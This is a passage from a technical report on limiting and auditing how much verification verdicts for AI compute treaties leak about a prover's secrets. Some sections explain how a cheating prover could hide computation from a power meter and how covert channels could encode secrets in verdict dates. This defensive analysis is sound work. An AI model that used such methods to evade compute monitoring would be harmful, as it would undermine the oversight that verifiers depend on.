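With min-entropy leakage, however, two reports can leak more on average together than the sum of what each leaks alone, even when their noise is independent. In an example from Kawamoto and colleagues, the secret has two values with probabilities of 90% and 10%, and each report is right 90% of the time. Suppose the verifier is 90% sure that a prover kept the cap. A single fail lowers this to even odds, so "kept the cap" is still as good a guess as any, and one report leaks nothing by this measure. Two fails from independent checks make "broke the cap" the better guess, so two reports raise the average chance of a correct guess from 90% to 97.2%, a leakage of 0.11 bits.

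Kawamoto and colleagues also derived a correction that makes the sum valid under any one prior, but the corrected limit here is 3.17 bits for a secret that holds at most one bit. Capacities are easier to use because the prover can add them without correction.

### Exact figures and differential privacy

The chip-count declaration adds only 10 bits to the total, but it makes ε infinite. For example, the prover declares band 400 with probability 1 if the secret is in that band and probability 0 if it isn't. No finite factor e^ε can bound the ratio of those probabilities, however much noise the prover adds to its verdicts.

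The US Census Bureau faced this problem in 2020. It added noise to most of its counts under a form of differential privacy, but published each state's total population exactly because the Constitution requires an "actual Enumeration" to divide House seats among the states. *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022) lists two other kinds of exact figure: the number of housing units in each census block, and the number and type of occupied group quarters, such as prisons and dormitories. The Bureau already treats these as public because local governments help keep its address list up to date.

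The algorithm first adds random noise to the counts. It then looks for a consistent set of records that stays close to the noisy counts and matches the exact figures. Abowd and colleagues say that keeping a figure exact is mathematically equivalent to accepting infinite privacy loss for it, and they leave the exact figures out of their accounting of privacy loss.

Bailie, Gong and Meng (2025) showed in *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken* that the algorithm meets its form of differential privacy if the comparison includes only possible censuses that share all the exact figures. They also proved that no finite privacy budget is large enough for the guarantee to hold if the comparison fixes only some of those figures.

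If the race on one person's record changes but the address doesn't, all the exact figures stay the same, so the guarantee still limits what the published data can reveal about the change. If the person moves from Ohio to Texas instead, both state totals change and the guarantee does not apply. Someone who already knew about every other Ohio resident could subtract them from the exact total and find out whether the Bureau had counted this person there. The guarantee covers two people who trade states, because the totals stay the same, but it is weaker because two records differ.

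A prover could lose more than this if it publishes its exact total computation for the year and adds noise to its daily figures, with an ε of 0.1 for each day. No two years with the same total can differ on just one day, because extra work on one day must be offset by less work on others. The remaining guarantee therefore applies only to changes on two or more days, and for two days the factor is e^0.2. A verifier that knew 364 of the daily amounts from elsewhere could find the last one exactly by subtraction. Bailie and colleagues warn that a privacy definition comparing only databases one record apart may have nothing to compare once some figures are fixed. *Formal Privacy Guarantees with Invariant Statistics* (2024) makes the choice of which databases to compare an explicit part of its definition.

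Publishing more exact figures can make ε look better. Bailie and colleagues calculated what ε would have been if the Bureau had swapped the locations of 5% of households instead of adding noise. Swapping households between counties in the same state gives an ε of 19.36, while swapping only households of the same size between blocks in the same small neighbourhood gives 11.37. The second method has the lower ε, but it leaves far more figures exact, so fewer possible censuses remain to compare. In the extreme case, the exact figures determine every record, and ε is 0 even though the whole census is public.

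Measuring in bits avoids this illusion because the exact figures count towards the total. Suppose a declaration has N possible values, and the noisy transcript for the year has a total of ε between any two secrets with the same declared value. Within each declared value, the general conversion from ε to bits shows that the column maxima add up to at most e^ε. Adding up all N values gives at most N × e^ε, so

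leakage ≤ log2 N + 1.44ε

With 1,024 bands and a total ε of 1 for the year, the limit is 11.44 bits. The proof compares secrets only within a band, so it requires only the weaker guarantee that still holds alongside exact figures.

The prover also has to check how many reports each fact affects. The Census Bureau fills in some missing responses by copying other people's records, so one person's answers can appear more than once. Bailie and colleagues put the ε for the main 2020 releases at 126.78, with δ = 10^−10. For someone whose record the Bureau copied once, ε is at least 364.31. Under a treaty, one day's training might affect a daily verdict, a monthly total and a power report, and the prover would have to include all three in that day's ε.

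### What the verifier already knew

A capacity bound holds for every prior, but the verifier's final chance of guessing correctly still depends on what it already knew. A leak of 32.95 bits raises the chance of guessing a random 256-bit key from 1 in 2^256 to at most about 1 in 2^223. If spies have already obtained all but 40 bits of the key, the same leak raises the chance to at most about 1 in 130, and if only 32 bits are missing, the bound does not rule out certainty.

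The 365-day example shows how outside knowledge can reduce the leakage from the verdicts while leaving the prover worse off:

| Start days the verifier considers possible | Chance of naming the day before the verdicts | Chance after a year of verdicts | Leakage from the verdicts in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 365 | 0.27% | 2.7% | 3.3 |
| The last 184 (from satellite images) | 0.54% | 4.7% | 3.1 |
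| Two (from power records) | 50% | 54.5% | 0.12 |

In the last row the verdicts leak very little because the power records have already revealed nearly everything. Since the prover cannot cap what satellites or informants report, a limit on its own reports guarantees only that they will not improve the verifier's odds by more than a stated factor, not that a secret will stay safe. That factor is an average under the verifier's own beliefs, so a badly mistaken verifier may learn more than the limit from one surprising verdict, as the warhead researchers' corrective learning shows.

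### Facts that no report mentions

A report can also reveal facts that the equipment behind it never examined. Alvim and colleagues (2014) retell the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork's example, in which someone who knows that Alan Turing was two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman can learn his height from statistics about Lithuanian women. Researchers call this *Dalenius leakage*, after the statistician Tore Dalenius, who proposed that a database should reveal nothing about a person that people could not learn without it.

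*Dalenius leakage* is easy to calculate if the correlation is known. Let z be the outside fact, x the secret that the check examines and P(x|z) the probability of x given z. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016) combines this correlation with the channel table to get a new table from z to the verdict:

D(y|z) = Σ over x of P(x|z) C(y|x)

The leakage about z is then the ordinary leakage of D. Suppose a cluster is working on one of ten equally likely projects, and only one of them needs a run above the cap. A check reports whether the run is above the cap and is right 90% of the time. The verifier is initially 90% sure that the run is below the cap, so by the min-entropy measure a single report leaks nothing about whether it is. But the same report raises the verifier's chance of guessing the project correctly from 10% to 18%, a leakage of 0.848 bits. Espinoza and Smith found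 more generally that, under a fixed prior, a report's leakage about the secret it examines does not limit its leakage about a correlated one.

Capacity does provide such a limit, as the results on maximal leakage showed. The check's min-capacity is 0.848 bits, the same as its leakage about the project, so it can't leak more about any correlated fact than about the project. Alvim and colleagues proved the same limit for Dalenius leakage, and Mestel showed that no lower limit holds if the verifier has not ruled out any value of the secret. Mestel's proof divides each value into equally likely pieces, much as the ten projects divide the two possible answers about the cap.

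The 10-bit limit on a chip-count declaration therefore also applies to what it reveals about next year's military budget, or about an ally that buys from the same supplier. The limit still holds if the verifier discovers the correlation years later. As before, this requires the outside fact to affect the report only through the chip count and not, for example, through how often the prover updates its declaration.

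### What a power meter can tell the verifier

Power use is one of the few kinds of outside data researchers have tested against a prover who is trying to cheat. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, asked how much hidden computation could escape a verifier who trusts a power meter and can confirm that the declared work ran in its declared number format. They express the answer as β, the ratio of the most hidden work the meter reading cannot rule out to the most declared-format work the machine could do in the same time.

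On Nvidia A100 chips, the measured energy per declared operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, depending mostly on the data. The verifier has to allow for data that uses the most energy, so a cheating prover can choose data that uses the least and spend the difference of 1.09 picojoules on hidden work. That is enough for about two hidden operations in a simpler number format, at 0.51 picojoules each. Uncertainty about the chip's idle power, a range of 41 watts, leaves room for more hidden work, equal to 0.26 of the machine's capacity.

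If the declared work uses 42% of capacity, the spare energy is enough for 0.42 × 2.14 + 0.26 = 1.16 machines' worth of hidden work. The chip also has time for it, because 58% of its time is free and the simpler format runs twice as fast. This is the worst case, so β is 1.16, assuming the prover can reach all the most favourable conditions at once. In actual runs that used as much energy as honest ones, Kimpson and colleagues hid up to 0.41 machines' worth.

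More information narrows the gap considerably:

| What the verifier also knows or assumes | β |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from rerunning it | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as the AI workloads in the tests | 0.071 |
| The chip's idle power is that of a chip in use | 0.059 |

Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it. Rerunning the work helps only if the verifier also knows the chip's clock speed; otherwise β stays at about 1. No method of observing clock speed from outside is ready to deploy. The measurements come from individual A100s and the chips' own energy counters, so a whole data centre with an external meter would probably leave more room for hidden work.

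β measures the verifier's ability to detect hidden computing and does not measure the prover's confidentiality. A high β does not mean that the meter reveals little. Kimpson and colleagues used only the total energy over a period, and they note that changes in power over time could help to distinguish training from ordinary use. A chip that goes from idle to full work draws several times as much power, so a meter that is useless for counting operations might still reveal the start day of a large run.

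Nobody has published the leakage of such a meter in bits, but counting the possible readings gives an upper limit. If the meter sends the verifier one reading a day with 1,000 distinguishable levels, a year of readings can leak up to 3,638 bits, more than a hundred times the 32.95 bits for the declaration and capped verdicts. The prover could avoid most of this leakage by sending the readings to the auditing environment and releasing only whether each one is consistent with the declared work. That would leak at most one bit a day, or nothing extra if the daily verdict already included the result.

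## Setting a leakage budget in a treaty

A leakage budget is an agreed upper limit, in bits, on what the verifier's observations over a stated period may reveal about a stated secret. The right limit depends on the secret. Ten bits are a negligible part of a model's weights and leave 246 bits of a 256-bit signing key unknown, but they are more than enough to identify the start day of a training run, which holds 8.5 bits.

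### What a bit is worth

A prover can work out a budget from the harm it is willing to accept. A leak of b bits multiplies the verifier's chance of a correct guess by at most 2^b. If that chance is p before the verdicts and the prover will tolerate at most q afterwards, then

budget = log2(q/p)

The tolerances in this table are invented, and each secret's possible values are equally likely at the start:

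| Secret | Bits it holds | What the prover will tolerate | Budget in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a model with 13 billion parameters | 208 billion | Loss of 1% of the file | 2.08 billion |
| Signing key | 256 | A 1 in 2^128 chance of a correct guess | 128 |
| Start day of the largest run | 8.5 | A 5% chance | 4.2 |
| Whether a cluster hosts a military model | 1 | A 60% chance | 0.26 |

The formula doesn't suit the weights, because a thief could use part of the file without guessing the rest. Their main protection is their size, and Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues describe upload limits that make copying the weights slow. The budget for the key is conservative, because even a verifier that could try 2^80 keys would succeed with probability at most 1 in 2^48.

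One stream of verdicts has to stay within all four budgets. A stream with at most three fails a year can leak up to 22.95 bits about any secret, which is within the budgets for the weights and the key but not for the other two secrets. For those, the prover has to rely on the check's actual error rates. With the false alarm rates in the 365-day example, a year of verdicts leaks 3.3 bits about the start day, which is within budget. But if hosting a military model doubles the false alarm rate from 1% to 2%, thirty daily verdicts use up the 0.26-bit budget for whether the prover hosts one. The prover would then have to stop the stream after a month, reduce the false alarms or accept a more than 60% chance that the verifier guesses correctly.

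### Strict limits on verdicts, loose limits on servers

Cankaya (2026) judges that leaking even a single-digit number of bits can matter for the auditing environment. That environment could be as small as three server racks, so Cankaya thinks it is practical to guard it with extreme caution. The paper leaves open what leakage budget, "if any", would be acceptable for technical failures and retries.

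That judgement is right for small facts such as the start day, but leaking nine bits of a well-protected key would do little damage. A single-digit budget would also leave very little room for equipment failures. With daily verdicts, allowing one missing verdict a year takes 8.5 bits and allowing two takes 16, the same as for equal numbers of fails. With monthly verdicts, allowing three takes only 8.2 bits, so a prover that wants a very small budget should start by asking for fewer verdicts.

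Cankaya accepts a much looser limit on covert signals from the prover's own servers, recommending a target of less than kilobits per second instead of zero. At one kilobit per second, 31.5 billion bits could leak in a year, about 86 million times as many as a year of daily pass-or-fail verdicts can carry. This limit protects the verifier, since a prover gains little from forbidden AI work if it can't get the results out.

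*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a proposal from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, has the same purpose. All traffic from the prover's machines passes through a device that records commitments to it. The verifier picks outputs at random, and the prover must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts them well. A token (a short piece of text) that the computation predicts with certainty can't carry a hidden message, while a choice between two equally likely tokens can carry one bit.

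Suppose, for illustration, that a server produces 10,000 tokens a second, averaging 0.01 unexplained bits each. It could smuggle out 100 bits a second, or about 8.6 million a day. That might be too little to be useful for hidden AI work, but it would be far too loose a limit for verdicts. The proposal would need a strict limit on verdicts too, because someone has to recompute the selected outputs and tell the verifier whether they match.

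### What a budget clause has to define

A limit of "128 bits" means little until the parties agree on what it covers:

| Term | Example | Risk if the clause leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | One signing key, at every site that uses it | Ten sites allowed 45.9 bits each could together leak all 256 bits of a shared key |
| Measure | Min-capacity, from the number of possible transcripts | An average such as mutual information can hide a rare but complete disclosure |
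| Period | The life of the key | An allowance that resets every January eventually covers the whole key |
| Observations | Verdicts, arrival times, missing verdicts and declarations | Arrival times within a one-hour window could add 4,312 bits a year |
| Retests | Two per check, hidden from the verifier | Visible retests lengthen the transcript |
| Exhaustion | A new key or an inspection | One side could use up the budget on purpose |

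A daily stream of verdicts released at noon, with at most three fails and three missing verdicts a year, can leak up to 45.9 bits a year. A yearly 10-bit declaration raises this to 55.9 bits. The total could reach 111.8 bits after two years and exceed 128 in the third, so the prover should replace its key every two years.

Retests add nothing to the leakage limit if the verifier can't see them. If the verifier sees one retest after each fail, a stream capped at three fails has 64,570,691 possible transcripts instead of 8,104,826. This raises the limit from 22.95 to 25.94 bits, an increase of about one bit per retest.

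Better equipment can reduce retests. AI chips can round numbers differently depending on the order in which they add them, so an honest rerun may not match the original. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) predicted the exact outputs of language models on four kinds of Nvidia chip from a record of the relevant hardware and software settings. Such predictions would remove rounding as an excuse for a mismatch, but screening software could still misjudge what a computation was for.

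Generous retests also help cheaters. Cankaya assumes that a cheating state wants to stay hidden, so the prospect of being caught once is enough to deter it. A state that can blame a failed check on a malfunction is less deterred. But a verifier that treated every malfunction as a violation would soon wreck the agreement. Cankaya proposes that the parties test the system for typical false alarms and agree on an investigation that reveals more at each stage until it establishes whether the cause was error or malice. The clause would need to set aside bits for those stages.

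Both sides could abuse the rule for what happens when the allowance runs out. A prover could trigger three harmless fails in January to avoid checks for the rest of the year. If running out led to an inspection, a verifier whose computer can block verdicts could use up the allowance to force an inspection. The clause also has to state that a permitted stop isn't a refusal to cooperate. Baker and colleagues note that the parties could presume that a refusal indicates a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation.

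### When the decision to stop leaks information

The parties may not know in advance how many verdicts they will need, for example if they agree to run more precise checks after a suspicious result. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) studies this problem for differential privacy. It defines a *privacy filter*, which halts the releases before the privacy loss exceeds a preset budget, and a *privacy odometer*, which reports an upper bound on the loss so far. Both guarantees may fail with a small stated probability.

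The usual composition theorems assume that the number of releases and the ε of each are fixed in advance. Rogers and colleagues proved that adding up the values of ε still gives a valid bound when they depend on earlier results, but putting them into the advanced composition formula may not. They constructed a filter that comes close to the formula's bound, and showed that an odometer must sometimes do slightly worse.

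A filter can also count in bits, deducting each verdict's min-capacity before the verdict is issued and halting if too little remains. Fifty verdicts at ε = 0.1 and five more precise ones at ε = 1 would use 50 × 0.070 + 5 × 0.548 = 6.2 bits. Applying the general conversion to their total ε of 10 would give 14.4 bits.

The proof that this works starts from the end of the stream. Suppose that after a given verdict, the column maxima for the rest of the transcript add up to at most 2^r, where r is the remaining budget. A verdict with a min-capacity of c bits multiplies this sum by at most 2^c, and the filter has already deducted c from the budget, so the bound also holds before that verdict. Repeating the argument back to the first verdict shows that the whole stream stays within the budget. The proof requires that each verdict use fresh noise and that the choice of whether to continue depend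 only on what the verifier has already seen.

A prover could easily break the second condition while trying to be careful. In the 365-day example, suppose it secretly decides to halt the stream if a fail falls on the true start day, because that verdict points to the right day. There is a 10% chance of such a fail, and a verifier that knows or guesses the rule can then infer from the halt exactly when the run began. The rule raises the verifier's overall chance of naming the day from 2.7% to about 10.2%, and the leakage from 3.3 to 5.2 bits.

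In *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers*, Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon (2026) examined how much extra information helps a privacy filter. The simplest filters use only the rules fixed in advance. Others also use the release methods chosen along the way, and a third kind can use the actual requests and answers as well. For some release processes, each step up in information allows arbitrarily more releases under the same privacy guarantee. But natural-seeming rules based on actual answers can fail to protect privacy. Taylor and colleagues proved that if a non-random filter relies only on the accumulated privacy loss and the current and future release rules, it can't be both safe for every process and even minimally useful.

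Random halting can allow more releases, but a verifier might suspect the prover of choosing a convenient moment to stop. A public counter would be simpler. Both sides could predict the halt, so the halt itself would reveal nothing new, though the prover would give up some verdicts that a better-informed filter might allow. An odometer should use the same public record, since a reading based on private data could also leak information.

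### Detection with fewer bits

A verifier can check thousands of records and receive only one bit. If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks n at random, then

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 3,000 checks all pass, the verifier can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of the records are false, assuming that every check of a false record detects it. At the same confidence, about 300 checks give a limit of 1%, and 10,000 give 0.03%. Cankaya notes that the number of checks needed doesn't depend on how much computation the data centre does.

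A combined verdict that all 3,000 checks passed gives the same assurance as 3,000 separate passes. The verifier loses information only when something fails:

| What the verifier receives | Limit in bits | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Every result | 3,000 | Nothing |
| The names of up to three failed records | 32.1 | Any further failures |
| The number of failed checks | 11.6 | Which records failed |
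| The name of one failed record | 11.6 | How many others failed |
| One combined verdict | 1 | The number of failures and where to look |

Naming one failed record out of 3,000 takes log2 3,000, or about 11.6 bits. The limit for the whole report is also about 11.6 bits, because including the case where everything passed brings the number of possible values to only 3,001. The name can also reveal timing, because the verifier logged when each hash arrived and can look up when the suspicious traffic passed the tap.

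The combined verdict is very sensitive to honest errors. If 0.01% of checks on honest records fail by mistake, a compliant prover will still receive a fail in 26% of combined verdicts. The auditing environment could instead report a pass if it found no more than three mismatches. It would then need about 7,750 checks to keep 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of records are false, but only 0.8% of a compliant prover's verdicts would be false alarms, and the verdict would still be one bit.

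Running more checks may be less of a burden than disclosing more information. Cankaya uses measurements of a zero-knowledge proof system to estimate that one GPU could prove about 108 answers a day from a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, 7,750 checks would occupy 72 GPUs for a day, or 0.036% of a data centre with 200,000 GPUs. A model a hundred times larger would need about ten times as many GPUs. However, this proof system doesn't reproduce the chips' exact rounding, a problem that is still unsolved for zero-knowledge proofs.

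Combining results over a longer period also leaks fewer bits, but it delays the warning. The verifier also loses sensitivity if it spreads the same number of checks over that period. If the prover falsifies a tenth of one day's records, only 0.027% of the year's records are false, so 3,000 checks spread over the year have a 56% chance of finding any of them. The auditing environment could instead run 3,000 checks every day and still release one verdict a year, but the verifier might then wait nearly twelve months to learn of a violation.

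### The covert-channel thresholds of the 1980s

In its 1980s criteria for secure computers, the US Defense Department set numerical thresholds for leaks through *covert channels*, which are ways for a program to pass on information against the system's rules. The department classed more than 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It considered less than 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings. It also recommended being able to audit the use of any channel that might exceed one bit every ten seconds.

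At 1 bit per second, the weights of the 13-billion-parameter model would take about 6,600 years to leak, but a 256-bit key would take a little over four minutes. Even at one bit every ten seconds, the key would leak in 43 minutes. The thresholds would therefore be useless for protecting the secrets that verdicts put at risk, although they made some sense for large files on computers of that time.

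*Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) identifies a deeper problem with limits on rates. It describes a channel whose first bit takes one unit of time, the second two, the third four, and so on. The channel's capacity is zero because its average rate falls towards zero, yet it can send four bits without error in 15 units of time. If each unit were a minute, it could send nine bits, enough for the start day, in eight and a half hours.

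Moskowitz and Kang proposed adding a *small message criterion* that sets limits on a leaked message's length, speed and accuracy. The parties could tighten these limits for more sensitive secrets. A treaty budget covers length and speed if it limits the total leakage over a fixed period instead of a long-run average. Min-capacity accounts for accuracy, because even an unreliable message can improve a guess.

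The Common Criteria, an international standard, later replaced the Defense Department's criteria. The current US security control, shown in CSF Tools' *SC-31*, calls on organizations to analyze covert channels and estimate their maximum bandwidth. It sets no universal threshold and is not included in the low, moderate or high security baselines.

### Disclosure limits in arms control

Arms control negotiators have limited disclosure without measuring it in bits. Under New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in 2011, the two sides exchanged telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test flight. Each side had to share data from the same number of launches, up to five a year, and chose which of its own launches to share. The 1991 START treaty had required data from nearly every test flight. Russia suspended its participation in New START in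 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

The Open Skies Treaty, which took effect in 2002, lets its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. It limits image resolution to 30 centimetres for ordinary cameras, 50 centimetres for infrared sensors and 3 metres for radar. A separate quota limits the number of flights. The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021, but the treaty remains in force among the other members.

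Neither treaty directly limited what one party could infer about another. Five missile flights could produce a great deal of data, and a single sharp photograph could reveal an important secret. But the parties could count launches and flights, and they could test a camera's resolution before it flew. Outside information can also make a disclosure limit less useful over time. For example, companies now sell satellite images about as sharp as the Open Skies limit allows.

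### Near-zero leakage or enough detail to attribute a violation

A prover has good reason to want almost no leakage, because it can't take back a secret once the verifier has learned it and may not know what the verifier already knows. According to Cankaya, there is practically no tolerance for leaks from the auditing environment to the verifier. Building more of these environments would create more places where information could escape, but sharing one between several data centres would require moving secret data out of those centres.

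The verifier needs enough detail to act on a fail verdict. Cankaya argues that broad totals, such as the computation used for training, reveal too little about whether a state followed rules on permitted models and forbidden uses. Even with detailed checks, a fail verdict alone does not show whether a state cheated or a machine broke. Cankaya cites the overconfident intelligence assessment of weapons of mass destruction in Iraq as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical evidence.

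A two-stage budget could partly meet both demands. Suppose the auditing environment releases one combined verdict a month, each based on 3,000 checks. After the first fail, it names one failed record and the stream stops for an investigation. There are 1 + 12 × 3,000 = 36,001 possible transcripts a year, so the stream can leak at most 15.1 bits a year, compared with 36,000 bits if every result were published. A compliant prover would usually reveal very little. The investigation would need its own allowance, and 15.1 bits would still be too many for a prover that wanted a counting limit to protect its start day.

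There is also a case against putting any number of bits in a treaty. A budget of 22.95 bits is an exact count of transcripts that holds only if no other signal gets out, but it can be mistaken for a precise measure of harm. The figure of 3.3 bits for the start day is even less reliable because it depends on false alarm rates that nobody has measured for a real compliance check. Moskowitz and Kang's channel shows that a correct number can still be falsely reassuring.

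These objections are stronger against using a single headline number than against calculating leakage. Without the calculation, negotiators might not notice that a year of precise arrival times can carry more than ten times as much information as the pass-or-fail verdicts. They could use bits to compare designs and then write the rule in terms that inspectors can count, as they did with missile flights. For example, the clause could allow three fails and three missing verdicts a year, with every verdict released at noon. Each side could calculate the 45.9 bits for itself before signing.

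## Auditing whether the budget was kept

An auditor can prove that a stream broke its budget by demonstrating one leak larger than the budget. Proving that it stayed within budget is harder, because the auditor has to rule out every way of leaking too much. Suppose a budget allows 128 bits about a signing key, and the parties test the equipment with a random 256-bit key that protects nothing. If a tester can read 140 bits of that key from the verdicts, the stream leaks at least about 140 bits. If the tester finds nothing, the equipment may be safe, or the verdicts may encode the key in a way the tester didn't think of.

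*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) makes the same distinction for differential privacy. A proof about an algorithm gives an upper bound on ε, while a successful attack gives a lower bound. If the two are close, the true value lies in a narrow range. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, the proof or the software contains a mistake.

A budget is an upper limit, so the parties need an upper bound on the leakage to show that they kept it. Tests are still worth running because they can reveal that the bound rests on a false assumption.

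### Controlling what leaves

The simplest way to get an upper bound on the leak is to control the output. The parties fix the message format and release times, make sure both receive identical copies of everything the equipment sends, and count the transcripts the rules allow. The resulting limit holds whatever happens inside the auditing environment, so the auditor only has to check that each message fits the format, arrives on schedule and stays within the caps.

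Cankaya and colleagues designed their network gateway so that parties who don't trust each other's processors can run this kind of check. An optical splitter gives the prover a copy of every hash sent to the verifier, and the prover recomputes the hashes, so an extra or altered bit shows up as a mismatch. The hashes also pass through a device that the prover controls, which forwards them on its own schedule. The verifier's processor uses another splitter to confirm that the device didn't change them. The splitters are simple enough for both sides to inspect, and Cankaya suggests making such parts easy to swap, so either side can take one to a laboratory at short notice.

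The same layout would work for verdicts, but a signal would be harder to detect. The prover can spot a single wrong bit in a hash because a hash has only one correct value, whereas a verdict comes from complicated software, so a fail that looks legitimate could also be a signal. The prover's own computer has to agree with every verdict, so the verifier's computer can't issue false fails, though it can still cause gaps. The number of transcripts includes every pattern of fails and gaps that the caps allow, so it covers both cases.

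Some fields in network traffic must be unpredictable, and a device that chose their values freely could hide a message in them. Cankaya and colleagues have the two sides generate these values jointly. Each side commits to a random number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two. Both sides can then check that the device used the agreed values. This method would not work for the noise added to a verdict, because a verifier that knew the random numbers could undo every flip. Noisy verdicts are therefore harder to audit than exact ones.

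The bit count is valid only if no information leaves by another route. Cankaya and colleagues list radio signals, power lines and heat as ways information could bypass their gateway, and leave them to physical monitoring.

### A ledger for one month

In this version of the 365-day example, verdicts go out at noon, and a year can have at most three fails and three missing verdicts. Each January, the prover also declares which of 1,024 bands its chip count falls in, which takes 10 bits. After each missing verdict, an investigation names one of four causes: the prover's computer, the verifier's, the third party's or the relay. Naming the cause takes up to 2 bits, so the parties reserve 6 bits for the year.

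The ledger for April, which covers days 91 to 120, might look like this:

| Day | What both copies show | Fails left | Gaps left | Limit so far in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 90 | Passes only | 3 | 3 | 49.6 |
| 91–99 | Nine passes | 3 | 3 | 50.5 |
| 100 | Fail | 2 | 3 | 50.6 |
| 101 | Nothing at noon (disputed) | 2 | 2 | 50.7 |
| 102–120 | Nineteen passes | 2 | 2 | 52.2 |
| 120 | Stated cause of the gap: the verifier's computer | 2 | 2 | 52.2 |

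The running total is 16 bits for the declaration and the stated causes, plus log2 of the number of verdict sequences that the rules allow up to that day. By day 120 the rules allow 76,983,749,181 sequences, which adds 36.2 bits. The total rises at the same pace whatever the verdicts are, because a pass also carries information if it could have been a fail. The parties could therefore calculate the last column in January. The total reaches 61.9 bits at the end of the year and 123.8 after two years, just within a 128-bit budget for a key that the prover replaces every two years.

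Both copies are blank for day 101, so the parties agree that nothing arrived, but they disagree about why. The prover suspects that the verifier's computer withheld its agreement as a signal, while the verifier suspects that the prover's relay suppressed a fail verdict. A splitter on the relay's input could partly settle this. If a verdict went in and none came out, the relay is responsible. If nothing went in, the parties have to examine the three computers.

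The gap counts against the allowance while the parties investigate its cause, and it should still count afterwards, because its date can carry the same information whoever caused it. If the parties removed it from the ledger once they knew the cause, the year could contain a fourth gap, and the limit would rise by about 6.5 bits.

A limit of 52.2 bits doesn't protect the start day of the largest run, which holds only 8.5 bits. The parties need a separate column for that secret, based on false alarm rates. With the rates assumed in the 365-day example, verdicts up to day 90 can leak 2.7 bits and verdicts up to day 120 can leak 2.9, compared with a budget of 4.2. Splitters can't confirm these figures, because the figures depend on how often the check fails honest workloads. The parties have to learn that rate from the check's code or from tests.

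### Counting a program's possible outputs

Analysts can find an upper bound on the capacity from a program's code without running it on any secrets. For a deterministic check, they only have to count the different outputs it can produce for a given challenge. To test whether there are at most two, an analyst can use an automated reasoning tool to search for three secrets that produce three different outputs. If the tool finds them, the capacity is at least log2 3 bits. If it proves that none exist, the capacity is at most 1 bit. A model counter, which counts the solutions of a logical formula, can count the outputs directly.

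Comparing copies of the program in this way soon becomes impractical. A year with at most three fails has 8,104,826 possible transcripts, so the analyst would have to compare 8,104,827 copies. The analyst can much more easily prove that each message from the final relay is a pass or a fail and that the fail counter never goes above three, then calculate the number of possible transcripts from those two facts.

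Whether such a proof is practical depends mostly on the program's size and structure. Cankaya cites an earlier system in which a small device checks an untrusted processor's work before releasing the processor's output. The prototype took 3,543 lines of hardware description code, which Cankaya considers small enough for formal verification. An auditing environment that reruns large AI models and judges what they were for is far more complicated. A prover would do better to analyse the relay thoroughly and assume everything behind it is rigged.

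Computer science also gives a general reason to expect auditing to be difficult. *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) studies how hard it is to certify that no permitted prompt makes a language model reveal protected text. Its general results cover any program that runs in polynomial time, which means within a fixed power of the input's size. Given a prompt that causes a leak, an auditor can quickly confirm the leak by running the program. Deciding whether any such prompt exists is NP-complete. Certifying that none exists is co-NP-complete for deterministic programs, so unless NP equals co-NP, some safe programs have no short certificate that an auditor could check quickly.

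Randomness makes certification even harder. If the program makes random choices and the rule limits the *probability* of a leak, one leaking run doesn't prove a violation, because the rule may allow rare leaks. The certifier has to establish, for every prompt, what fraction of the random choices lead to a leak. Feng and Stiller prove that this problem is complete for the complexity class co-NP^PP, which adds a counting problem to the search over prompts.

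These results describe the hardest cases, and a particular small program may still be easy to certify. Feng and Stiller also point out that a trusted filter that replaces every leaking output with a safe one gives a guarantee even if no one certifies the model behind it. A fixed-format relay does something similar for verdicts.

Feng and Stiller's definition of a leak doesn't fit verdicts perfectly, because it relies on a judge program to recognise protected content in the output. They say that leakage no efficient decoder can recognise is outside their model. If someone rigged the stream to encode a key in the dates of its fails, a judge program without the code would treat it as an ordinary list of verdicts, but the limit from counting transcripts would still hold.

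### Estimating leakage from samples

When the code is too complicated to analyse, testers can run the check many times on known secrets and record the outputs. The traditional method, used by the well-known tools leakiEst and LeakWatch, fills in the channel table with the observed frequencies and calculates the leakage from it. *F-BLEAU* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2019) reports that LeakWatch needs many more examples than the number of secrets multiplied by the number of outputs.

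The table has a manageable 730 entries for one pass-or-fail verdict and 365 start days. It has about 3 billion entries for a year's stream of verdicts with at most three fails, and each example is a simulated year.

Cherubin and colleagues' tool, F-BLEAU, also uses *nearest-neighbour* methods. If an output has never appeared before, they guess the secret from the most similar outputs that have. This helps when similar outputs tend to come from the same secret, as with running times. The researchers tested the methods on artificial systems whose true leakage they knew, and on real location data from San Francisco:

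| System | Examples needed by counting frequencies | Examples needed by the best nearest-neighbour method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 secrets, 10,000 outputs, little noise | 35,016 | 333 |
| 100 secrets, 10,000 outputs, more noise | 152,904 | 68,058 |
| 100 secrets, 100 outputs, random table | 10,070 | 10,070 |
| 2 secrets, 10,000 outputs, designed to mislead nearest neighbours | 22,908 | 29,863 |
| Locations hidden by continuous noise | Not applicable | 19,961 |

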